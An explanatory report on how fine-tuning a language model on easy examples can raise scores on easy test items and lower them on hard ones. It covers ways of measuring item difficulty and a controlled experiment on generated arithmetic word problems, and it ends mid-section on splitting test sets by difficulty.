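# When fine-tuning on easy examples raises scores on easy test cases and lowers them on harder ones

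## What does it mean to fine-tune on easy data and lose on hard cases?

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a chosen set of examples, usually to make it better at one kind of task. If all the examples are easy, the model can get better at easy problems of that kind and worse at hard ones than before. Suppose a model solves 60% of two-step arithmetic problems and 20% of ten-step ones. After training on two-step problems alone, it might solve 75% of the two-step problems and only 10% of the ten-step ones. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a controlled experiment and describes it as a train-test mismatch.

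Developers have good reason to train on easy examples, which cost less to collect and have fewer labelling errors. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even people who have physics PhDs, or are studying for them, can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised problems wrong. But a developer who checks only the average score can miss losses on hard items, because gains on easy ones offset them.

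### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first set these through pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model tends to continue the user's text even when the user wants a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue by asking the same question about Germany and Italy, whereas a model with some fine-tuning would answer that the capital is Paris.

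In this report, "base model" means the model just before a given round of fine-tuning, whatever training it has already had. Many writers reserve the term for a freshly pretrained model, but the broader sense is more useful for judging what that round did. A base model in this sense may already follow instructions well and may solve a fair number of hard problems.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the base model's parameters and adjusts them on pairs of texts, each a problem together with a given solution. The aim is for the model to reproduce the solution when it sees the problem. The quantity that training drives down is the token loss, or negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a solution of $T$ tokens, let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $t$, given the problem and the part of the solution that comes before. Liu and colleagues take the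 average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_T}{T}.$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is their mean, 0.80. Most of that loss comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability. If training raises the probabilities to 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.13.

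As Lambert points out, this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers leave the problem's tokens out of the sum so the model learns to write solutions, not problems. The adjustments are also smaller. For OLMo 2, an open family of models, the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

Training sums this loss over the training solutions only. If every training problem is easy, the sum has no term for hard problems, so training doesn't penalize a parameter change for making the model worse at them. Because the model uses the same parameters for easy and hard problems, fine-tuning on easy ones can lower its scores on hard ones. This won't always happen, since a change that helps with easy problems may well help with hard ones too.

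The token loss also measures imitation rather than accuracy. To measure accuracy, an evaluator usually lets the model write its own solution and checks whether the final answer is right. A model can improve at imitation without becoming more accurate, most obviously when solutions are long.

Long solutions are common because many training sets include a chain of thought, the written reasoning steps before a final answer. Hase and colleagues reproduce a word problem about how much a man pays a driver in a year. The man works 5 days a week for 50 weeks and lives 30 miles from work. He pays $2 a mile for the trip there and back each day, plus a bonus of $150 a month. The chain of thought calculates 250 working days, $120 a day, $30,000 a year for the trips and $1,800 in bonuses before giving the answer, $31,800. In SFT, every token of those steps counts towards the loss, so the model learns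 a way of working, including how much to write, as well as the answers.

### Test sets and distribution shift

A model's score on its training examples is a poor guide to what it can do, since it may have memorised them. Developers therefore score the model on a test set, a group of examples they keep out of training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the convention as one that allows any use of the training set and ranks models by their test scores.

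People usually interpret a test score by assuming that the training and test examples are independent random draws from one distribution, meaning a source of examples with fixed proportions of every kind. If a bank of exam questions is 70% easy and 30% hard, a random split leaves roughly those proportions in both parts, and accuracy on the test part is a fair estimate of accuracy on further questions from the same bank.

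Distribution shift occurs when the test examples, or the examples that users later bring, come from a different distribution than the training examples. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes models that have excellent test accuracy but fail badly in use when the data suddenly change.

A train-test mismatch is a difference between the distribution of training examples and the distribution of test examples. Difficulty is one of many ways the two can differ, and it is the one that matters here. The rules of arithmetic are the same for a two-step problem and a ten-step one, and the questions can follow the same template, but the training and test sets contain different mixes of easy and hard problems. Developers often create this mismatch themselves, for example by training on the easiest third of a mixed question bank and leaving the test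 set unchanged. A mismatch can exist without the model getting worse at anything, because the term describes the examples and not the model's performance.

### Gain over base

Whether the model did get worse is a question about two models on the same test items. The evaluator sorts the items into difficulty tiers, groups of items of similar difficulty, by some measure such as the length of the written solution or the share of models that fail. For each tier $d$ the gain over base is

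$$G(d) = A_{\text{tuned}}(d) - A_{\text{base}}(d),$$

the accuracy of the fine-tuned model minus the accuracy of the base model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, calculate this difference for ten tiers in each of six datasets. A negative value means that fine-tuning did harm in that tier. The pattern at issue is a positive gain on easy items together with a negative gain on hard ones. In the arithmetic example the gains are +15 points on two-step problems and −10 points on ten-step problems.

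A smaller gain on hard items is different from a loss. If accuracy on the ten-step problems had risen from 20% to 23%, the developer might be disappointed that the gain was only 3 points, compared with 15 on the easy problems, but the model would still be better at both. Published descriptions do not always distinguish the two results, so readers need to check whether performance on hard items rose or fell. Kordi and colleagues use "limited generalization" for results that include small gains, no gains and losses. Liu and colleagues write that the model "fails to transfer this improvement" to harder cases, which understates their result, because performance on those cases fell.

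Fine-tuning causes a loss on hard cases only if the model scores lower on them than the base model did. If a fine-tuned model solves 75% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, the gap is not evidence of harm, because hard problems are hard for the base model too, and it may have solved only 20% of them. A model trained on easy data may also do worse on hard problems than one trained on hard data, but that is not a loss relative to the base model. Hase and colleagues study easy-to-hard generalization, which is performance on hard test data after training only on easy data. They found a smaller gain when the training questions were very easy, but even third-grade science questions, placed in the prompt as examples, left a model better at college-level questions than it was with no examples.

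The measured loss also depends on how many hard cases the base model solved. If it solved none of the ten-step problems, its gain there cannot fall below zero, however much damage the training did. A zero gain in the hardest tier is therefore ambiguous unless we also know the base model's accuracy there. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that, more generally, a model can appear to forget little simply because it got little right to begin with.

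### Overfitting, failure to transfer and forgetting

Fine-tuning can give disappointing results in other ways that are easy to confuse with this one. The table shows invented gains, in percentage points over the base model, for a model fine-tuned on easy arithmetic problems. The unrelated task could be translation, for example.

| Outcome | Training problems | New easy problems | New medium problems | New hard problems | Unrelated task |
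|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-test mismatch with a loss on hard items | +15 | +12 | +1 | −7 | 0 |
| Overfitting | +30 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| Failure to transfer | +15 | +12 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| General forgetting | +15 | +12 | +8 | +5 | −9 |

Overfitting shows up in the column for new easy problems. An overfitted model does very well on the problems it trained on and poorly on new ones that are no harder. Its gain on hard problems is also negative, so identifying the pattern requires both a negative gain on hard problems and a positive gain on new easy ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two cases using two gaps. The in-distribution generalization gap is the shortfall on new examples from the training distribution, and the extrapolation gap is the further shortfall when the test distribution is different. The standard remedy for overfitting is more examples of the same kind, but adding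 more easy problems does not narrow a mismatch in difficulty.

When fine-tuning fails to transfer, the model gets better at new easy problems and its accuracy on hard ones stays the same. Kordi and colleagues found nearly this result on ARC, a set of school science questions, where training on one tier hardly changed accuracy on the others. The training doesn't help with hard problems in this case, but a developer loses nothing by using the fine-tuned model. When accuracy on hard problems falls, the base model would have been the better choice for them. The average can hide this loss. Across three tiers of equal size, the changes in the first row of the table average +2 points.

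General forgetting affects abilities outside the fine-tuned task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) uses the standard term, catastrophic forgetting, for cases where fine-tuning on a narrow task improves performance on that task and degrades broader abilities from pretraining. In the table, the model improves at arithmetic of every difficulty and gets worse at translation. Averages can mislead here too. In an experiment in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on medical exam questions. Its accuracy on four other tasks changed by only 0.05 points on average, although 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

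The distinction between forgetting and a loss on hard items is less firm than the others. Harmon and colleagues count an item as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards. By that definition, every ten-step problem that the model used to solve and now gets wrong is also forgotten. The two rows of the table differ in where the losses occur, on harder items of the same task or on other tasks. A model can show both kinds of loss at once, and one process may produce both.

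A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model with extra training on program code may respond to a question about who was president of the United States and then continue into code, which makes the answer hard for an evaluator to extract from the output. Putting a few examples in the prompt eased the problem. A "loss" on hard items is therefore, first of all, a loss of accuracy under a particular prompt and scoring method.

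## How is the difficulty of an example measured?

There is no standard definition of a hard item, so whether fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy on hard items depends on which items the evaluator calls hard. Liu and colleagues use four measures in a single paper: the number of operations in a problem, the length of its reference solution, the base model's loss on that solution, and another model's pass rate. Other researchers use human ratings or item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. These measures can rank the same problems quite differently, so a result about hard items under one measure may not hold under another.

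### Operations and solution length

A program that generates problems can also set their difficulty. Liu and colleagues use iGSM, which produces word problems in the style of grade-school maths. It builds a graph of quantities, with links showing which depend on which, and then turns the graph into English sentences. In one example, a backpack holds 7 calculators, a second holds 8 times as many, and the number of hole punchers in a third is 22 times the sum of the two. The answer is 6, because iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23 to keep the numbers small. The text also mentions label makers and other items that the solver can ignore.

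For some problems, difficulty can be measured by the number of operations in the solution. An experimenter can raise this number one step at a time without changing the format, although the problem text also gets longer. Most real problems can't be measured this way, and the count doesn't reflect what the model has already seen. For example, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch to find paths through mazes, and measured difficulty by the number of operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs. The model solved 80% of new mazes from the generator that had produced its training set, but only 5 out of 100 grids with no walls, which are about the simplest path-finding problems.

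For ordinary problems, researchers often measure difficulty by the length of the reference chain of thought. Liu and colleagues sorted OpenMath, a large collection of maths problems with worked solutions, into seven groups by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. To justify this measure, they checked how often a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, solved each problem in 32 attempts. Problems with longer solutions had lower pass rates.

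*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) found the same tendency in 607 new problems written by mathematicians and olympiad medallists. Five models made five attempts at each problem. The Spearman correlation between solution length and failure rate was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no consistent relation, and −1 means one reverses the other. Question length also correlated with failure, at 0.28. With a correlation of 0.32, many problems with long solutions can still be easy, and many with short solutions can be hard.

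This is partly because length depends on the writer. One person writes out every line of algebra, while another skips lines or finds a shortcut. If a model wrote the solution, length may also reflect how familiar the problem was. Palod and colleagues found that the length of their model's written reasoning roughly followed the number of operations the A* search algorithm needed on mazes like those in training, but the relation disappeared on very different mazes.

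### Loss and pass rate

The base model's negative log-likelihood on the reference solution measures how difficult an example is for the model about to be trained. Liu and colleagues calculated it for OpenMath with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and grouped the examples by loss, from 0.4–0.6 up to 1.8–2.2. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.61, and a loss of 2.0 to about 0.14. The calculation takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

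However, the loss depends on how the solution is written as well as on the problem, so unusual notation or phrasing raises it even if the reasoning is simple. Averaging over tokens can also hide a single hard step. Suppose the model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.95 and the decisive token a probability of 0.01. The average loss is only about 0.10. A solution in which every token has a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 and looks harder, though the model may well answer that problem correctly more often.

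A pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct, is closer to what people usually mean by difficulty. Measuring it takes more compute, since the model has to write many complete solutions, and it requires answers that a program or a person can check. An error in the answer key can make an easy problem look impossible.

A pass rate also depends on the model. OpenMath's pass rates come from a 72-billion-parameter model, and a problem that this model nearly always solves may be too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger base model benefited from a wider range of training difficulties than a weaker one, and they conclude that difficulty matters relative to the base model. A description of data as "easy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model. Liu and colleagues' study of data size gave similar results when difficulty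 was measured by loss or pass rate instead of length, which suggests that the choice of measure did not produce those results.

### How many samples does a pass rate need?

If a model has probability $s$ of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that $K$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-s)^K$. For $s = 0.1$, this is 0.43 with 8 attempts and 0.19 with 16. Using 8 attempts is common in practice. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) labels a problem "hard" if the model fails all 8 attempts, "easy" if it solves the problem every time, and "medium" otherwise. Under this rule, a problem with a true pass rate of 10% has a 43% chance of being labeled "hard" and is otherwise almost always labeled "medium".

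Two studies from 2026 measured how much difficulty labels change when the measurement is repeated. In *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), 19.31% of the problems still unsolved after 8 attempts were solved by the 16th. Only 0.43% of those still unsolved after 16 attempts were solved by the 24th, which suggests that 16 attempts may be enough to identify problems a model never solves.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) estimated how many attempts per problem are needed to label hard problems consistently. They took 1,023 maths problems and counted a problem as hard if a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved it at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two independent labellings as the number of problems in both hard sets divided by the number in at least one. Using a statistical model, they estimated this agreement at 0.63 for 8 attempts per problem,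 0.73 for 16 and 0.88 for 128. Agreement of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts. Measurements at 40 and 64 attempts, which they made after fixing their predictions, fell within the predicted ranges. The required number depends on how many problems lie close to the cut-off, so it will differ for other models and datasets.

Reliability is lowest in the middle of the range for the same reason. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports this pattern for grading criteria, the separate points on which a grader marks an answer. Pass rates from two sets of 8 samples correlated at about 0.94 to 0.96 across all criteria, but at only about 0.71 across the uncertain ones.

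Combining several noisy labels doesn't necessarily help. Chakma and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that had combined labels from five training runs to find "unlearnable" problems, dropping a problem if any run had marked it as never solved. On their data, this rule left 74 problems, while dropping only those that all five runs had marked left 228. Of 218 problems excluded as never solved, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

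Random errors of this kind matter less when an evaluator only wants averages over broad tiers, because most of them move a problem into a neighbouring tier. Using the same samples to define the tiers and to score the base model is worse. If the hard tier contains the items that the base model failed 8 times out of 8, and those failures also count as its score, its accuracy on that tier is zero by construction. Any later success will look like a gain from fine-tuning, and a loss cannot appear. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring the base model again on fresh samples, or by taking the tiers from other models.

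### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, from a table of who answered what correctly. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter logistic model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the test-taker, here a language model, and $\beta$ is the difficulty of the item. Only the difference between them matters. A model with $\theta = 1$ has a probability of 0.73 of solving an item with $\beta = 0$, and 0.12 of solving one with $\beta = 3$. For a stronger model with $\theta = 3$, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.50. An item's difficulty is thus the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right.

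A fitting program estimates $\theta$ and $\beta$, which can't be observed directly, by searching for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. In the basic form of the fit, it sets each item's $\beta$ so that the expected number of correct answers to that item equals the observed number.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this method to a simple average failure rate because, they argue, difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are. This matters when different models have answered different items. If every model has answered every item, the basic Rasch fit ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. It also provides a scale on which differences in difficulty have a definite meaning and can be compared with differences in ability.

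Kordi and colleagues applied the Rasch model to existing answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with benchmark results for language models. Depending on the dataset, they had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models. The six datasets were ARC (school science), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories).

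After estimating $\beta$ for every item, they sorted each dataset by difficulty and split it into ten equal-sized bins, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). Each bin holds about 1,200 questions in MMLU-Pro and about 76 in MuSR. Difficulty in these bins is relative to the dataset. For example, the leaderboard uses only the hardest of MATH's five official levels, so even bin 0 of MATH contains only problems that the dataset's creators put in the top level.

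Several checks supported the ranking. Fits to a random quarter, half or three quarters of the models gave almost the same order, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.998. Newer Qwen3 models, whose answers were not used in the fit, also scored lower on harder bins. Kordi and colleagues checked the hardest bins for wrong answer keys and found few. GSM8K's hardest bin had five, less than 4% of the bin.

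Variety among the models seems to matter more than their number. Sun and colleagues estimated most of their difficulties from only 12 models, chosen to range from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the estimates stayed stable when they left models out. By contrast, *RIDE* (2025) describes estimates from 11 models, all in the Qwen series, and these difficulties correlated poorly with both observed accuracy and human ratings.

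More elaborate versions of item response theory add parameters for guessing and for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Kordi and colleagues tried these and found the results unstable. A four-parameter version gave middling difficulty scores to questions that no model had answered correctly. The Rasch model avoids this problem, but it assumes that all models find the same questions hard. A law question in an "easy" bin may therefore be hard for a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in law.

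### How far the measures disagree

Kordi and colleagues compared their fitted difficulties with simpler measures. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations, including the highest ones they found.

| Measure | Dataset | Correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
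| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The negative figures for answer length may not contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that longer solutions go with lower pass rates, because "answer" covers different kinds of text. In MATH it is a worked solution, and the two studies agree. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and the length of an answer option probably has little to do with the amount of reasoning behind it. Length looks like a usable but rough measure of difficulty for worked maths solutions and a poor one elsewhere. The result for reasoning steps is harder to explain, since the measure works moderately well in GSM8K but not at all in MATH.

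School grade and expert ratings also had little relation to the fitted difficulty. The hardest bin includes a third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got that question wrong. An eighth-grade question about the effects of dams is in the easiest bin. Grade labels are coarse, and Cabrera and colleagues call them largely subjective, partly because school systems differ.

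How difficult people find an item is still relevant to models. Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, fitted item response theory to the answers of about 1,000 people and found that neural networks were generally worse at the items people found hard. In their sentiment task, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, two of the three networks became less likely to get the hardest items right as the training set grew. Lalor and colleagues suggest that some of these reviews were ambiguous. An item can look difficult because people disagree about the right answer, and more skill won't necessarily help with that.

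Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 language models. These are simple predictors, used here to estimate a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activations. On problems from the AMC, a US school maths competition, the predictions correlated with human difficulty labels at about 0.88. Difficulty derived from models' own performance was much harder to predict. This does not contradict Kordi and colleagues, because a network's activations can carry information about which problems people find hard even if the network fails on different ones. In *RIDE*, difficulty estimates fitted to 35 models' results correlated at only 0.34 with human ratings of competition problems.

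### Can a language model judge difficulty by reading?

Asking a language model how hard an item is takes less compute than sampling answers from many models, but the estimates correlated only weakly with actual difficulty in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions whose difficulty was known from real students. The models also saw the correct answers. The correlation averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.41 on SAT maths. More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the student data.

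In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked models to sort reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. They scored the results with quadratic weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure penalises confusing easy with hard four times as heavily as an error of one level. The best prompted model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled questions, scored 0.625. At its default setting, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, recognised fewer than 5% of them.

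Both studies judged the models' estimates against how hard the items were for students, so the poor scores don't by themselves show that models misjudge what is hard for models. Li and colleagues tested that separately by checking whether a model's difficulty ratings predicted its own mistakes, and found that the predictions were close to random guessing. For now, a developer who wants to know which items are hard for a model needs to run the model on them.

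## What did the controlled experiment find?

Liu and colleagues ran their controlled experiment on iGSM problems, where the number of operations sets the difficulty. They fine-tuned each copy of one model on problems of a single difficulty, then checked at which difficulty levels it had become better or worse on test problems.

### How iGSM builds a problem

iGSM comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They wanted to train models entirely on problems they had made themselves, because nobody knows exactly which maths problems are in the internet text used for pretraining. The generator can produce a practically unlimited supply. Ye and colleagues estimate that problems with 15 operations alone have at least 7 billion different solution templates, even if numbers, names and sentence order don't count as differences. A small model can't memorise that many.

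The generator starts from a hierarchy of things that contain other things, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks. For each problem, it picks a few items from the hierarchy and sets which of them appear inside which. In its graph of quantities, an arrow from A to B means that B is calculated directly from A. The arrows never form a loop, so the quantities can always be calculated in some order. The generator writes sentences only for the quantities it has defined directly, then shuffles those sentences and adds a question.

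Here is a short problem of this kind, in more natural English than iGSM's templates produce:

> The number of crates in each van is 3 times the difference between the plums and the pears in each crate. Each basket holds 6 lemons. Each crate holds 4 more plums than pears. Each crate holds 9 pears. How many pieces of fruit are in each van?

The lemons are irrelevant because the vans contain only crates. No sentence gives how many pieces of fruit are in a crate, so the solver has to know that pears and plums are both fruit and add their numbers. Every value is a remainder after division by 23.

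| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pears per crate | given | 9 | 1 |
| Plums per crate | 4 + 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Crates per van | 3 × (13 − 9) | 12 | 2 |
| Fruit per crate | 9 + 13 | 22 | 1 |
| Fruit per van | 12 × 22 = 264 | 11 | 1 |

This problem has six operations under the counting rule in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). A quantity with $t$ arrows leading into it contributes $\max(1, t-1)$ operations. Three arrows lead into the number of crates per van, from the plums, the pears and the source of the constant 3, so it contributes two. A value that the problem states directly contributes one. Quantities that the question doesn't need contribute nothing, and the reference solution leaves them out.

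Harder problems have more operations, so a model has more chances to make a mistake. If a model got each operation right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 83% of 6-operation problems but 54% of 20-operation ones. Accuracy can fall faster than this on problems longer than any in training. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. It correctly answered 98.8% of new problems with 15 operations, 83.3% of those with 20 and 58.0% of those with 23.

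### The design

Liu and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained extensively on mathematics. They created the base model for the rest of the experiment by training it for one pass through 14,000 iGSM problems, 2,000 at each level from 2 to 8 operations. This stage made the model familiar with iGSM's unusual wording and arithmetic. Otherwise, later fine-tuning at any level might have raised scores just by teaching the format.

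They then fine-tuned separate copies of this base model, each on problems of a single level, for three epochs (passes through the training set). They compared results by test difficulty for copies trained on problems with 6, 10 or 14 operations, using either 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Six operations is within the range the base model had already been trained on, and 14 is far outside it.

Fine-tuning ran for three epochs on 5,000 examples in batches of 16, which is about 940 parameter updates, compared with about 875 in the whole first stage. A copy fine-tuned on six-operation problems therefore received more updates on that one level than the base model had received on all seven.

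The test set had 50 new problems at each level from 2 to 20 operations, or 950 in total. Twelve of the 19 levels required more operations than any problem the base model had been trained on in this format during the first stage. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds and reported them as changes from the base model.

### Two kinds of failure

The copy fine-tuned on easy problems got better at easy test problems and worse at harder ones. Its overall accuracy also fell, which is less surprising given that 14 of the 19 test levels have more than six operations. On a test of mostly short problems, its overall accuracy could have risen.

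Fine-tuning on too few very hard problems, by contrast, lowered accuracy by a similar amount at every level of the test. The overall score was again lower than the base model's, so the two averages alone would not have shown that one copy had improved on part of the test.

The two failures differ most clearly on new problems of the same difficulty as the training examples. The easy-trained copy improved on these and got worse only on longer problems, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the extrapolation gap. The hard-trained copy got worse even on new problems like those it had trained on. Its training loss had stopped falling, so the trouble was not simply that training had ended too early. The copy had fitted its training solutions without getting better at new problems of the same length, which is an in-distribution generalization gap. Liu and colleagues think this gap also caused the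 model to forget abilities it already had, which would explain the losses on easy problems.

As the training set grew, fine-tuning on harder problems began to raise accuracy on hard test problems, while extra easy problems brought only limited gains. This fits the diagnosis, since more examples of the same kind can reduce poor generalisation but not a mismatch in difficulty. Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on test error with a separate term for each gap, and only the generalisation term shrinks as the number of examples grows.

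The cause of the drop in scores is less clear for the hard-trained copy than for the easy-trained one. The hard-trained copy was trained on 14-operation problems, so some of its drop on two-operation problems could come from the reverse mismatch, with training problems harder than the test problems. Its drop on 14-operation problems is better evidence of poor generalisation, because those test problems are as difficult as the training problems.

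Liu and colleagues also tried Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a variant of SFT that multiplies each token's influence on the update by the probability the model already gives it, so low-probability tokens change the model less. DFT's overall results depended less on the difficulty of the training data, and it could beat ordinary SFT when the problems were too hard for the number of examples. With enough data, SFT did better. Large updates from low-probability tokens may therefore cause much of the damage when the training problems are too hard. However, the DFT runs also used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate used for SFT, which might have reduced the damage without any reweighting.

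### Was it the easiness that did the harm?

The easy training set was narrow as well as easy. The base model was trained on problems with 2 to 8 operations, but fine-tuning used only six-operation problems. This lack of variety might explain at least part of the drop in scores on longer problems. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could fine-tune one copy on the original mix and another on six-operation problems only, with the same number of examples. Each run that Liu and colleagues compared used a single level.

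There is some reason to think variety in the training data matters. Ye and colleagues trained a model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, with more short problems than long ones, and it still solved many that were longer than any it had seen. Puduppully and colleagues list its reported accuracy as 91.8% at 20 operations and 76.8% at 23, counting a solution only if every step passed a check. When they repeated the training procedure, they got 77.0% and 39.7% by the same standard, much lower but still far from total failure. So training only on easier problems doesn't by itself prevent a model from solving harder ones. But these models trained on about 51 million problems, compared with 5,000 or 10,000 in the fine-tuning runs, and they had no earlier ability that training could damage. The comparison therefore suggests that a lack of variety could have caused the loss, but doesn't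 establish that it did.

Text length is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues gave each problem about four graph edges for every three operations, so problems with more arithmetic also had longer text. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, compared iGSM problems with 2, 5 and 10 operations and found that the words that help predict one another lie farther apart in problems with more operations. They also trained a separate model on each set, and the models trained on longer problems made more use of the positional signals suited to long distances. A copy fine-tuned on short problems might therefore do worse on long ones partly because it has become less suited to long texts. One way to check would be to add irrelevant sentences to six-operation test problems, which would lengthen the text without changing the required calculation.

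The distinction matters to a developer choosing a remedy. If narrowness caused the drop, a broader set of easy problems might be enough, but if the model needs practice with long solutions, the developer has to find some. Otherwise the distinction may not matter much, because hard problems in real use are often longer too, and a collection of easy examples is often less varied.

### How firm are the numbers?

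Each level has 50 problems, so one problem changes that level's score by two percentage points. A small drop at one level therefore means little, but a consistent drop across many neighbouring levels is much harder to attribute to chance.

Scores also vary between training runs, and a larger test set doesn't remove that variation. Puduppully and colleagues tested on 4,096 problems per level, yet two runs of the same recipe scored 58.0% and 47.3% on problems with 23 operations. At 15 operations, the longest in training, the same two runs were within 0.3 points of each other. The variation was larger beyond the training range, which is also where a loss from easy training would appear. Averaging over three seeds reduces this problem, but three seeds are few if single runs can differ by ten points.

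The lowest scores also need careful interpretation. About 15% of the iGSM problems in Puduppully and colleagues' tests had the answer 0, because any product with a zero in it is zero. A model that always answered 0 would therefore score about 15%, while random guessing among the 23 possible answers would score about 4%. A base model that scores close to 15% on twenty-operation problems may have almost no ability to lose on them.

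A model can also reach the correct answer to a long problem through faulty steps. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers from Puduppully and colleagues' main model had steps that failed their check. In some cases the model used a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero, so the mistake didn't affect the answer. A score based only on final answers can therefore overstate how well a model solves the hardest problems, both before and after fine-tuning.

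### Would longer training have changed the result?

Liu and colleagues compared the models after three epochs, when the training loss had converged, but test scores can keep changing after that. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked several models during fine-tuning on long maths solutions. Scores on tasks outside mathematics often fell at first but ended above the base model's.

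One comparison used Qwen3-14B-Base, fine-tuned on about 20,000 maths examples. The model scored 64.2% on a test of following instructions before fine-tuning, 59.8% after one pass through the examples, and 68.9% after eight passes in a separate run. Both runs had 640 updates, but the eight-pass run used larger batches. An evaluator who saw only the one-pass run would have concluded that training on maths made the model worse at following instructions.

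It is unclear how far this applies to iGSM. Ren and colleagues studied transfer to other subjects rather than to harder problems of the same kind. Their solutions could also run to 16,384 tokens, while a six-operation iGSM solution takes a few lines. Short, regular solutions are probably easier to fit, so three epochs may have been enough. Scores at several points during training would show whether the drop on hard problems was still growing, had levelled off or had begun to reverse.

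The breakdown by difficulty also comes from one small model and one family of problems. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned other models on ordinary maths and science data, but reported only average scores for those runs. The closest related experiment is in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). They trained a 100-million-parameter model on similar generated problems with 2 to 10 operations and scored it separately on short, longer and much longer ones. Their second stage used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, so their experiment doesn't test whether the SFT result would recur in another model.

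## How does splitting a test set by difficulty expose the loss?

A benchmark score is an average over items, so the overall gain from fine-tuning is a weighted average of the gains in the difficulty tiers. If tier $d$ holds a share $w_d$ of the test items, then

$$G_{\text{overall}} = \sum_d w_d \, G(d).$$

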